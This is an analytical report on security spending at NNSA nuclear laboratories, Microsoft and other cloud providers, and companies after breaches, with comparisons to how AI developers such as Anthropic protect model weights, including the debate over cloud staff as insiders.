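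Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the suspension, saying "compliance doesn't equal security". She argued that an assessment shows a company's defenses on one day, while attacks keep changing, and that CMMC protects data but does nothing to keep a factory's machines running. Both points are fair, but for now she has replaced an outside check every three years with a self-check at the same interval, so defenses are checked no more often than before. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), Davies's predecessor Katie Arrington opposed loosening the standard.

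Many contractors have continued their CMMC work during the pause. In a survey by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments, most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working toward it, and security spending was largely unchanged, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. The respondents were probably more committed to certification than most contractors. But large contractors may keep demanding certificates from their suppliers even if the Pentagon does not require them.

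## What does the United States spend to guard its nuclear weapons laboratories?

The United States budgeted about $1.6 billion for security and cybersecurity at its nuclear weapons sites in fiscal 2026, or 6.3% of the budget of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). This Department of Energy agency oversees the design laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia and the plants that make weapon parts, and it pays contractors to run them. NNSA spends a far larger share of its budget on security than the big banks do. It bases its security spending on the attackers each site must be able to defeat, not on a target percentage.

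### The main budget lines

Congress settled the fiscal 2026 amounts in January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026), and that fiscal year ended in September. The 2027 figures are still only a request, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing draft spending bills on November 16. The totals come from the Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Overview*.

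| Budget line | 2026, enacted | Share of NNSA total | 2027, requested | Share of NNSA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Security | $1,245 million | 4.9% | $1,306 million | 4.0% |
| Information technology and cybersecurity | $688 million | 2.7% | $935 million | 2.9% |
| Cybersecurity alone | $357 million | 1.4% | $450 million | 1.4% |
| NNSA total | $25,404 million | 100% | $32,802 million | 100% |

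Defense Nuclear Security pays for guards, fences, vetting and similar protection. Combined funding for it and cybersecurity would rise about 10% in 2027, but their share of the budget would fall from 6.3% to 5.4% because NNSA wants to spend much more on factories for warhead parts.

Part of that fall comes from how the budget is presented. A 2025 law gave NNSA another $3.9 billion, most of which it planned to commit during fiscal 2026. Including that money, the 2026 share was already 5.5%. NNSA's administrator told Congress that the request was 12% above the previous year with the extra money included, and 29% above without it (Williams, 2026).

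The total also depends on what counts as security. NNSA had $449 million in 2026 for moving weapons and nuclear material around the country, mostly in convoys with armed federal agents. It had another $117 million to prevent tampering with weapons or the equipment that makes them, and AI developers worry about similar tampering with their training data. Including both amounts raises the share to 8.5%. The Department of Energy also budgeted $441 million for "specialized security activities" run from headquarters, some of which may protect the laboratories.

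### What the money buys

The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities*, a volume of its 2027 budget request, splits the $1.6 billion into seven parts.

| Purpose | 2026, enacted | Share of security total | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | $666 million | 42% | $689 million |
| Cybersecurity | $357 million | 22% | $450 million |
| Physical systems, such as alarms and barriers | $235 million | 15% | $251 million |
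| Planning, testing and incident reporting | $123 million | 8% | $155 million |
| Control of classified information | $80 million | 5% | $62 million |
| Clearances, badges and vetting | $77 million | 5% | $83 million |
| Accounting for nuclear material | $64 million | 4% | $65 million |

NNSA has more than 2,200 armed officers, who protect over 6,000 buildings and 60,000 people. The guard budget comes to about $300,000 per officer, which includes training, weapons and vehicles as well as pay. One post staffed day and night needs about five officers, so it costs around $1.5 million a year.

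Guards alone make up 3.7% of the workforce. About 86% of the $150 million for cybersecurity at individual sites pays for staff. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, that adds another 520 people and raises the share to about 4.5%. Including people who handle vetting, material accounting and agency-wide cyberdefense would raise it further. NNSA's security headcount share may therefore fall within the 5–10% that Anthropic expected for its own security and related work, though most of NNSA's security staff are armed guards.

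Spending per worker is easier to pin down, at about $26,700, compared with about $4,700 at Bank of America.

The vetting line covers clearance decisions, badges and visits by foreigners. It also funds the Human Reliability Program, which continues to check the health and behavior of people in the most sensitive jobs after they are cleared. It apparently excludes background investigations, so the government probably spends more than $77 million on vetting.

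Spending on controlling classified information pays for work that an AI developer would also need, such as sweeps for hidden listening devices. It would fall by 22% in 2027, and the Department gives no reason for the cut in its explanation of changes. The Department may have moved some of the work to the planning line, which would grow by $32 million.

Cybersecurity accounts for 52% of NNSA's combined budget line for information technology and cybersecurity, nearly five times the average share of IT budgets in the IANS survey. But NNSA pays for its weapons supercomputers and their software from a separate $866 million program. Adding that program to the IT total cuts the share to 23%, so the ratio depends mostly on whether the analyst counts the large computers, as it does at an AI developer. The laboratories also buy some of their computing out of overhead, so the true share is probably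 below 23%.

### Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia

The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Tables* (2026) give the security budget lines for each site, and its *Laboratory Table* (2026) for Livermore gives the same detail. Neither separates guards from vetting at individual sites, or cybersecurity from other IT. This section also includes two production plants for comparison: Y-12 in Tennessee, which processes and stores bomb-grade uranium, and Pantex in Texas, which assembles and dismantles weapons.

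| Site, 2026 | Defense Nuclear Security | IT and cybersecurity | Site total | Defense Nuclear Security share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $156 million | $41 million | $5,125 million | 3.1% |
| Livermore | $101 million | $84 million | $2,646 million | 3.8% |
| Sandia | $95 million | $63 million | $3,205 million | 3.0% |
| Y-12 | $219 million | $20 million | $2,423 million | 9.1% |
| Pantex | $180 million | $14 million | $1,182 million | 15.2% |

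Pantex spends five times as large a share on physical security as Sandia does, mainly because of what it holds. In 2008, Sandia got rid of its nuclear material that needs the strictest protection, and Livermore did the same in 2012. Both still hold many secrets, but they no longer need to be able to repel a large armed attack.

Los Alamos holds large amounts of plutonium, but security is a small share of its budget because that budget is by far the largest of the five sites. Under the 2027 request, its total budget would rise by 32% and its security line by 3%, so the share would drop to 2.4%. This drop would not mean that the plutonium had become less dangerous or the guards less capable.

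These site figures are also imprecise. Livermore's figure includes Argus, an alarm and access system that it manages for other sites, and Sandia's includes a research center for physical security. The figures also exclude the security costs paid by other government agencies and companies that hire the laboratories. The Department of Energy estimated those payments at $51 million for 2026, more than half of it at Sandia. Including them raises Sandia's physical security spending from $95 million to about $122 million a year.

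### How the attackers set the budget

The Department of Energy's design basis threat is a classified policy that describes the attackers its sites must be able to defeat. It covers how many there might be, what weapons and vehicles they might bring, and whether an employee might help them. Officials base it on what intelligence agencies think terrorists and other enemies could do.

They then grade each site by the material it holds. A site with at least two kilograms of plutonium or five of uranium-235, in pure forms such as metal ingots, is in Category I, the top grade. If intruders could only carry the material away, guards may be able to stop them on the way out. But some material could be used to set off a crude nuclear explosion on the spot, so guards have to keep intruders from reaching it at all, which takes more people and stronger walls.

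Next, analysts look for weaknesses by tracing every path an attacker might take to the material and estimating how long each fence, door and wall would delay the attacker. An alarm helps only if it leaves the guards enough time to respond. In a standard method that Sandia helped develop, the effectiveness of the defenses is the chance that guards intercept the attackers in time, multiplied by the chance that the guards then win the fight.

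Suppose attackers need eight minutes to get from the fence to a vault, and guards need five to reach them. The sensors at the fence have a 90% chance of detecting the attackers, and the guards have an 85% chance of winning. The site would then stop about 77% of attacks. The real requirements are classified, but if this site had to stop 90%, it would fall short. Adding guards until they had a 95% chance of winning would raise the figure only to 86%. The site would also need better sensors, and with a 97% chance of detection it would stop 92% of attacks.

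If the extra guards fill four posts around the clock, they cost about $6 million a year, and the sensors add a one-time expense. The site would need the same improvements even if its research budget were half as large, so NNSA can learn little from a ratio about whether a site spends enough.

Sites also stage mock attacks in which a trained team tries to reach the material. Both sides use weapons that fire lasers instead of bullets. A Department office outside NNSA independently checks security and safety. The office had $86 million in funding in 2026.

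Each site's contractor writes a security plan that lists the protective measures and the resources they require, and NNSA has to approve it. Congress decides how much of the money to provide. The 2027 request would pay for new demands such as plutonium work at Los Alamos, defenses against drones and higher wages for guards. It would also fund replacements for barriers, cameras and other equipment that the Department of Energy says is well past its intended life.

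In practice, a tight budget can influence how officials define the threat, because defending against a weaker attacker costs less. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Department's latest threat definition assumed a smaller attack on most sites than intelligence agencies had estimated. The budget plans for later years also seem to be based more on a formula than on specific security gaps. Defense Nuclear Security's budget would grow by exactly 2% a year from 2028 to 2031, which is probably just an allowance for inflation.

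Mock attacks can also give misleading results. In June 2003, guards at Y-12 won all four rounds of an exercise, although computer simulations had predicted they would lose two. The Department's inspector general found that some of the guards had seen the simulations beforehand.

### The 2012 intrusion at Y-12

Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences at Y-12 and reached the outer wall of the building that stores the country's bomb-grade uranium. They hung banners, splashed human blood and hammered on the concrete. The building was a few years old and had cost about $549 million.

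The alarms worked, but false alarms were so common that guards were slow to take them seriously. A camera that could have shown the three intruders had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance. The first officer to arrive did not immediately secure the intruders. The inspector general described "troubling displays of ineptitude" and criticized the backlog of repairs. Federal managers had left much of the checking to the contractors, an approach some of them called "eyes on, hands off".

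NNSA stopped nuclear work at the plant for about two weeks, replaced the company that supplied the guards, and reportedly cut the main contractor's fee by more than $10 million. A court ordered the activists to pay about $53,000 for the damage.

NNSA said the uranium was never in danger, and it may well be right. The fences are meant to detect and delay intruders, and the thick walls and armed guards inside are meant to stop them. The activists never tested those inner defenses. But in the same minutes, a team with explosives could have started breaching the wall.

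Y-12 was already one of the most heavily guarded places in the country, and a working camera would have cost very little compared with its guard force. More repair money might have helped, but only if managers had treated a broken camera as urgent. NNSA has since also tried to reduce what it has to guard, budgeting $54 million in 2025 for a project to shrink the area at Y-12 that needs the strictest protection. This should eventually reduce spending on guards and sensors.

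### Lost secrets at Los Alamos

In July 2004, Los Alamos reported that two classified computer disks were missing. Its director stopped nearly all work, and some parts of the laboratory took months to return to normal. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed. Staff had created bar codes for them but never attached the codes to any disks. The GAO collected estimates of the shutdown's cost, which ranged from about $120 million to $370 million, mostly for wages paid while people could not do their usual jobs.

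The laboratory then tightened its control of disks and other removable storage. By October 2006, the government had spent tens of millions of dollars on security upgrades there. That month, local police answering a call at a trailer home in the town found drug equipment and hundreds of pages of classified documents, some printed and some on USB drives. A contractor's employee with a clearance, whose job was to scan old documents, had taken them home. She said she had done so to catch up on work, and investigators found no evidence that she had passed them to anyone.

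The inspector general found that the laboratory had left USB ports open on classified computers and applied some of its security rules inconsistently. Neither the laboratory nor federal officials had monitored the systems closely enough. The Department of Energy proposed fines of $3.3 million against the laboratory's old and new operators. The 2004 loss, which turned out to be imaginary, had cost far more than that in lost work.

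The guards and fences at Los Alamos did not stop the employee, because she was allowed to be there and had a reason to handle the documents. Blocking the USB ports would have cost almost nothing and would have stopped her from copying files to a drive, but it would not have stopped her from walking out with printed pages.

### Are model weights more like uranium or like a bomb design?

Anyone stealing bomb-grade uranium has to carry it past the guards, though the 25 kilograms needed for a simple bomb would fit in a large water bottle. NNSA also spends $64 million a year weighing, measuring and counting nuclear material, partly to detect theft. But someone who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so taking inventory would not detect the theft.

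Uranium can also stay locked in a few vaults that only a small number of people enter. An AI developer loads copies of its weights onto thousands of chips, often in several data centers. Thousands of employees and millions of customers use the models every day. Most of them can't access the weights, but the computers that hold the weights have to keep answering requests from outside.

The full 6.3% is a poor benchmark for an AI company because about 60% of NNSA's security money goes to guards, physical systems and material accounting. An AI developer needs guards at its data centers too, but doubling their number would not stop a thief who copies the model weights over a network.

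Weapon design information is a closer parallel to AI developers' secrets than plutonium is, because people can copy it, send it abroad or remember it. NNSA spent $513 million on cybersecurity, control of classified information and vetting in 2026, or 2.0% of its budget and about $8,600 per worker. These figures make a fairer comparison, but they are still rough because they exclude the guards who protect classified computers and include vetting that also protects plutonium.

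The best-known theft of a nuclear design happened at Los Alamos. In 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bombs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. This saved the Soviets time, but they still had to build reactors and produce the plutonium before they could test a close copy in 1949. A frontier model's weights are as easy to copy as a design, but they are nearly ready to use. The thief mainly needs to find hardware to run the model.

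Like defense contractors, the laboratories keep classified work off the public internet and limit it to people with clearances. Many scientists work through virtual desktops, which show them the data on a screen while the files stay on a central server. A developer could protect an unreleased model in much the same way, though this would slow its researchers somewhat. Once it sells access to the model, it can no longer isolate the weights from the internet as completely.

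Isolation also helps when a supplier makes a mistake. In July 2025, hackers used a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into systems at many organizations, including NNSA. The Department of Energy said the damage was minimal, and no classified information is known to have leaked. NNSA could not have removed the flaw from Microsoft's code by spending more on security, but it kept its most valuable secrets on other networks.

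## How much do the largest cloud companies spend, and did more money fix Microsoft's weaknesses?

The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, announce very large figures for security, but these don't show how much they spend to protect themselves. In the best-known pledges, made in August 2021, Microsoft promised $20 billion over five years and Google promised $10 billion. Both sums mix internal protection with work for customers and the public. Microsoft's record since then is still a useful test of whether more spending improves security. State hackers broke into the company twice after the pledge, and it responded by putting the equivalent of tens of thousands of engineers on security. They have closed many known gaps, though nearly all the evidence of this progress comes from Microsoft. The gaps the hackers used would probably have cost little to close.

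### What the pledges amount to

The companies made their pledges around a meeting with President Biden. According to the White House's *Biden Administration and Private Sector Leaders Announce Ambitious Initiatives* (2021), Google planned to expand "zero-trust" programs, which require users and devices to prove who they are even inside a company's network. It also planned to help secure open-source code and the software supply chain. Microsoft planned to spend its money on building security into its designs and delivering "advanced security solutions".

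| Company | Pledge per year | Share of revenue in 2021 | Share of revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $4 billion | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | $2 billion | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The pledges fell as a share of revenue because both companies' revenue grew by more than half while the pledges stayed fixed. Microsoft's 2.4% is far higher than Bank of America's 0.9%, but the bank's figure covers mostly its own defenses. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the $20 billion would "advance our security solutions", in a post reproduced in Windows Central's *Microsoft commits $20 billion to advance cybersecurity following meeting with President Biden*. Redmondmag's *Microsoft 20B Cybersecurity Investment* (2021) noted that Microsoft also used the occasion to promote its security products to federal agencies.

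Most of the 2.4% could have gone to developing those products rather than to protecting Microsoft. Microsoft's security sales had passed $20 billion a year by January 2023, and the whole company was spending about 13% of its revenue on research and development. If the security business spent the same share, which is only a rough guess, developing its products cost about $2.6 billion a year. That would leave $1.4 billion of the yearly pledge for everything else, or 0.7% of Microsoft's revenue at the time, which is close to what the big banks spend.

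Google's pledge has a similar problem. In 2022, Google paid $5.4 billion for Mandiant, a firm that investigates breaches for other companies. If Google counted that purchase, it alone met more than half of the pledge. Google later agreed to pay $32 billion, more than three times the pledge, for the cloud security company Wiz.

The five years ended in August 2026. The pledges gave no starting budget and didn't define what counts, so even if a company said it had kept its promise, the claim would be hard to check. Nadella said in 2015 that Microsoft spent about $1 billion a year on security research and development. That spending could have quadrupled just because the company had more security products to build.

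In 2021, Amazon offered free security training to the public and free login devices to some cloud customers, but it didn't pledge a sum. Meta, which runs huge data centers mainly for its own services, has given a figure that is even harder to use. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate in January 2024 that Meta had spent around $5 billion on "safety and security" in the past year and had about 40,000 people working on it. The spending would be 3.7% of Meta's 2023 revenue, and the 40,000 people would equal more than half its number of employees. But much of this work is finding and removing harmful posts, and many of the people doing it work for contractors.

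### How one stolen key opened government mailboxes

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email in Microsoft's cloud belonging to 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a US government body of officials and private experts that investigated major cyberattacks.

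When someone logs in to a cloud mailbox, the login system issues a token, a small file that identifies the person to the mail server. The system signs the token with a secret key so that the mail server can verify that it is genuine. Whoever has the key can make valid tokens without knowing anyone's password. The hackers had somehow obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016.

That theft should have done much less damage. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but did not. The key was also supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let tokens signed with it open business and government mailboxes. Together, the two mistakes gave the hackers access to almost any mailbox in the service.

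The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion, because its security staff had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that customers could get only with a more expensive license. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had obtained the key, including theft by an insider and an attack with a quantum computer, but nine months later it still didn't know. In September 2023 it had published a likely explanation. It soon found that it had no evidence for this explanation, but it didn't correct the post until March 2024.

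The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Microsoft replaced its consumer signing keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a large cloud outage. It never finished building a system to replace them automatically, and it had no alert for old keys. Other large cloud companies had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack. The same hackers had been linked to a 2009 campaign that hit Google, and the board said all the other major providers had since redesigned their systems to deal with stolen keys.

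Some of this comparison depends on what Microsoft's competitors told the board about their own defenses, and they had little reason to disclose weaknesses. But the case against Microsoft holds without their accounts, because an automatic key replacement system is a modest project for a company that size. If it took 50 engineers two years at $300,000 each per year, it would cost $30 million, or less than 1% of one year's share of the $20 billion pledge.

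The board also found that Microsoft had "deprioritized" investment in its own security. This is compatible with the pledge, since a company can spend billions on security products while the team that manages its signing keys is short of engineers. The board suggested that Microsoft's leaders consider delaying new cloud features until security had substantially improved, so that features and security work wouldn't compete for the same people. Anthropic did something similar in its spring 2026 push.

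### The Russian intrusion

Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into Microsoft's corporate email in late November 2023, while the board was still investigating the Chinese intrusion. They tried common passwords on many accounts until one worked on an old test account that had no multifactor authentication. From there they took over an old test application that still had broad access to company mailboxes. They read the email of senior executives, security staff and legal staff for several weeks before Microsoft noticed in January 2024. Two months after disclosing the attack, Microsoft said the hackers had also accessed some of its source code and internal systems.

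Multifactor login belongs to SL1, the lowest level on RAND's scale. Microsoft could afford it, and nearly all of its important accounts probably had it. But attackers need only one exception, and finding every exception is hard for a company with hundreds of thousands of accounts and decades of old software. Security is therefore harder for Microsoft than for a young AI developer, which has fewer forgotten systems, though developers that grow as fast as Anthropic may be accumulating them quickly.

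### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had launched its Secure Future Initiative in the same month the Russian hackers got in. It expanded the program in May 2024, a few weeks after the board's report became public, and Nadella told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. The program has six areas:

- login systems and secret keys
- separation between customers' and Microsoft's own cloud environments
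- networks
- the systems engineers use to build software
- monitoring for attackers
- fixing flaws and responding to attacks

Microsoft also tied pay to security. From its 2025 financial year, a third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses depends on cybersecurity. Nadella asked for a smaller bonus for the 2024 financial year, and the board cut it roughly in half, to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose to $79 million, mostly in stock, so he lost only about 7% of what he would otherwise have received. Pay rules like this may matter more for lower-level employees. Every employee now has a security goal in performance reviews, which gives an engineer a reason to spend a week removing an old application when the manager wants a new feature.

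Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the work since the program began at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or about 31,000 person-years. At $250,000 per person-year, that work would cost $7.8 billion, nearly two years of spending under the 2021 pledge.

Microsoft had about 228,000 employees, so 34,000 is 15% of its staff. But the program had been running for about 17 months by then, so the effort averaged 22,000 people at a time, or just under 10% of staff. This is the top of the range that Anthropic expected for its security and related work, and many times JPMorgan's 1.2%.

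Neither percentage is the share of staff who hold security jobs. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company had added 1,600 security engineers that financial year and would add another 800 in the next. Those 2,400 people are 7% of 34,000, so most of the work must have come from people Microsoft already employed. Many of them were probably product engineers who spent part of their time on security. Microsoft would report the same number if 68,000 engineers outside the security department each spent half their time on security.

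Much of the work also improved software that Microsoft sells. When its engineers fix a login service that both the company and its customers use, the cost could count as internal protection or as product development. A bank that buys the service pays for this work through its license fee, which may not look like security spending. Some of the effort was a one-time cleanup, like Anthropic's, while a department's headcount measures how many people do the job every year.

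### What the effort has achieved

Microsoft fixed the specific weakness behind the 2023 theft fairly quickly. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* covers the company's September 2024 update, which described improvements to its login systems and software supply chain. By then, Microsoft was storing the keys that sign login tokens in dedicated hardware and replacing them automatically.

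The fourth progress report came out in July 2026. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) includes these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| User and device pairs with phishing-resistant multifactor login | 99.97% |
| Unused applications removed | 1.4 million |
| Resources no longer open to the public | More than 732,000 |
| Software-building pipelines blocked from unapproved package sources | 83% |
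| Methods for detecting attackers | More than 350, over 100 of them new this year |

The first two rows directly address how the Russian hackers got in. According to Practical 365's *Practical Protection*, an earlier report had put phishing-resistant login at 92% of employees' ordinary work accounts. The two percentages measure different things, but the improvement looks real. Removing 1.4 million unused applications is also impressive, and it gives some idea of how many Microsoft had let accumulate.

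Progress on the program's formal goals has been slower. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are nearly complete and twelve that have made significant progress. An earlier Microsoft update listed 28 objectives, of which five were nearly complete and twelve were well advanced. If there are still 28, the total in these groups has risen from 17 to 18, and the other ten are further behind. This comparison is uncertain because Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new* states that the objectives may change over time.

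Most of these results measure how widely Microsoft has installed a defense, which is easier to count than how well it works. If the company had 500,000 user and device pairs, 99.97% coverage would leave 150 without the stronger login, and the Russian hackers needed only one account. Better measures would be how often hired testers reach a signing key and how long they can use it before anyone notices.

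Outsiders have found serious problems since the program began. In July 2025 the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema discovered that he could create tokens in his own test environment and use them to become an administrator at almost any organization that used Microsoft's cloud login service, because an old interface failed to check which organization a token came from. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and found no sign that anyone had abused it. But like the Chinese intrusion two years earlier, the flaw involved a mistake in how Microsoft checked tokens, and it was in the area where the company had worked hardest.

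The SharePoint attacks that reached NNSA came in the same month. Microsoft had issued a patch, but it was incomplete and hackers got around it. The flaw affected servers that customers run themselves, so the attacks are weaker evidence about Microsoft's own cloud. Also in July, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. American "escorts" supervised the engineers but often lacked the skill to judge their work. Microsoft stopped the practice for Defense Department systems after the story appeared. Checking who works on a sensitive system costs some money, but giving up cheaper labor was probably the bigger expense here.

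Senator Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission in September 2025 to investigate Microsoft for "gross cybersecurity negligence". He blamed an outdated form of encryption, which Windows still supported by default, for helping hackers attack the hospital company Ascension. Microsoft replied that the old encryption was used in a tiny share of its traffic and that switching it off at once would break customers' systems. A larger security budget at Microsoft would not remove this problem, because the customers have to replace their old software too.

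This suggests that the initiative has made Microsoft considerably safer than in 2023, though still not safe. We can't tell from a few flaws how many others its engineers prevented, and a company with over a billion customers will attract more researchers and hackers than most. The review board, which was best placed to judge, no longer exists because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. Companies in other sectors also spend more after a breach, but few have had an outside investigation as thorough as the board's to compare the results with.

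### What an AI developer inherits

When a developer rents computers from a hyperscaler, the provider supplies guards and locks, vets its technicians, destroys old disks and patches the software that separates one customer from another. The largest providers also design some of their own security hardware. Amazon, for example, built its Nitro system so that its staff have no way to log in to the machines customers are using, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine this claim. Few AI developers could afford to build anything similar alone.

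The developer still has to protect whatever it puts on those machines. It decides which employees and programs can read the weights, holds or manages the encryption keys, and watches for unusual access. It also has to secure its own laptops, code and staff. Amazon's physical security didn't prevent Capital One's 2019 breach, described earlier, because the hacker got in through a firewall that the bank had misconfigured in Amazon's cloud.

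One useful defense the developer is responsible for is limiting how fast data can leave. If the weights take up two terabytes and the connection allows one megabyte per second, copying them takes about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit works only against thieves who have to use the network, so it does little against someone who can physically open the machine.

The provider's mistakes also put the developer at risk. The State Department could not have prevented the theft of Microsoft's signing key, and it detected the hackers only because it had paid for extra logs and written its own alert. Microsoft has since made more of its logs free. An AI developer needs staff who can do the same kind of monitoring, even with the best cloud contract available.

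Using several clouds adds to the risk. Anthropic has spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Suppose a developer keeps its weights with four providers, each with a 1% chance per year of a breach that exposes them. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is 3.9% per year. If one provider's risk is 5% instead, the total rises to 7.8%, and that provider accounts for more than half of it. A customer as large as Anthropic can probably insist on better protection than the standard contract includes.

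### Do cloud staff count as insiders?

A cloud company could also steal the weights of AI models it hosts. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic had promised to protect its weights against such theft and probably couldn't. The promise is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which contains the ASL-3 Security Standard. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a web forum where AI safety researchers often debate, published the post on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft's data centers would also host its models.

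His argument starts from the policy's list of attackers, which includes corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic in AI and run data centers that hold its model weights. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines. A chip needs the weights in usable form to run the model, so a skilled team could probably copy them from the machine's memory.

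Habryka didn't think this was likely. He guessed a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. He also didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. His complaint was that the company wasn't keeping a promise.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud without exception. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, said the scenario was outside the policy because the May 2025 change excluded "sophisticated insiders", who in his reading can include people at a cloud provider. He doubted that cloud providers had teams for stealing from their partners, and said that at this level of capability he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists.

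The two sides also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covers, which depends on who has access to systems that process the weights. Habryka thought that, with cloud staff included, it could cover 2,000 to 3,000 people rather than the 50 to 100 he and others had assumed. Karnofsky replied that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, most of whom work at Anthropic. He believed the company was well protected against cloud staff who could touch the machines but lacked that authorization, though he said he didn't know all the details.

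Habryka has the better case on the wording. Most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people, and the company's changelog supports this. It explains the May 2025 exclusion by referring to the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", wording that Anthropic kept in the July 2026 version of the policy. Another reason it gives is that large numbers of people are more likely to get dangerous help by defeating a model's safeguards than by stealing its weights. That may well be true of terrorists, but it doesn't address a competitor that wants the weights for itself.

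Anthropic is probably right that a cloud company is unlikely to order a theft from a customer. It would be a crime, and a company caught stealing from one customer could lose many others. A rogue technician, or a foreign spy who has taken over a technician's account, is a more realistic danger. Systems like Nitro are meant to stop such people, but physical access is hard to defend against. In October 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers defeated the memory protections in leading server chips using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

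Habryka was more worried about Microsoft than about Amazon or Google because he believed its data centers were less secure, but he said he wasn't confident of this. The review board's findings lend his view some support, but they concern login systems in 2023 and are little evidence of who can open a server today.

Stronger protection against the provider is at least partly available. With "confidential computing", a chip keeps its memory encrypted and must prove it is running approved software before it receives the key to the weights. This adds engineering work and can slow the model down, and the 2025 attacks show that it still depends on keeping unauthorized people away from the hardware. If Anthropic's commitments cover cloud staff, Anthropic has to pay for such measures, or pay its providers to install them, along with cameras and independent checks on who enters the server rooms.

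It is harder to tell whether Anthropic has to do this under its current policy, because the policy no longer sets a fixed list of controls for future security levels. Instead, Anthropic will argue that its protections are good enough against particular attackers. It has also promised a yearly outside review of whether it follows its procedures, but that review won't judge whether the protections work. An outside reviewer of its risk reports could ask whether a technician at each cloud provider could copy the model weights, and publish the answer without describing the defenses.

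## Do spending surges after breaches show that firms had spent too little before?

Many companies, including Microsoft, have put much more effort into security after a serious breach. This is weak evidence that they had been spending too little, because they may have learned something new or been forced to spend more. How the attackers got in is usually better evidence. Equifax and SK Telecom had neglected cheap protections despite clear warnings, while at JPMorgan and Target, part of the increase was planned spending that the breach sped up. An AI developer can't wait until its model weights are stolen to learn how much it should have spent.

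### When an increase is evidence

A company spent too little if it passed up a protection that was available, affordable and worth buying given what it knew at the time. In *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, Gordon (2007) told Congress that whether a protection is worth buying depends on its expected benefit, which is the possible loss multiplied by the reduction in the chance of that loss.

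Suppose a protection costs $10 million a year, and a company thinks it would cut the yearly chance of a $500 million breach from 3% to 2%. The protection would save $5 million a year on average, so the company reasonably refuses to buy it. Then hackers break in, and investigators conclude that the chance was 10% and that the protection would have halved it. By that estimate, the protection would save $25 million a year on average, so the company buys it. Its spending surges, though both decisions were reasonable given what it knew at the time. If an internal audit had found the 10% chance before the company refused, refusing would have been a mistake, but outsiders would see the same budget.

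Spending can also rise because a regulator orders it or the company wants to reassure customers. Some companies may count one-time repairs and compensation as security spending. Hindsight can also make earlier spending look inadequate, because the flaw that attackers used is much more obvious after the breach than it was among thousands of others.

### Four companies before and after

| Company | Spending before | Spending after | Did it last? |
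|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | $250 million in 2014 | Nearly double, planned for 2015 and 2016 | Yes, about $600 million in 2019 |
| Equifax | About $83 million a year before 2017 | At least $200 million a year, including related technology | A court order required it for five years |
| Target | No yearly total published | $100 million for chip cards | One-time project |
| SK Telecom and its broadband subsidiary | 93.3 billion won in 2024 | 143.4 billion won in 2025 | Planned to stay near that level through 2029 |

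JPMorgan's spending was already rising before its breach. In April 2014, Jamie Dimon told shareholders that the bank would spend more than $250 million that year and have 1,000 people working on cyberdefense, according to ALTA's *Chase Plans Enhanced Cybersecurity Efforts* (2014). He predicted that the effort would "continue to grow exponentially", Softpedia reported. That summer the bank discovered that hackers had taken contact details for 76 million households and 7 million small businesses.

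In October, Dimon said the bank would probably double its security budget within five years (Fortune, 2014). Finextra's *JPMorgan Chase to double cybersecurity spending* describes a later regulatory filing in which the bank expected to spend nearly twice the 2014 amount in each of 2015 and 2016. Doubling steadily over five years would have meant spending about $287 million in 2015 and $330 million in 2016, so the faster schedule added as much as $380 million over the two years.

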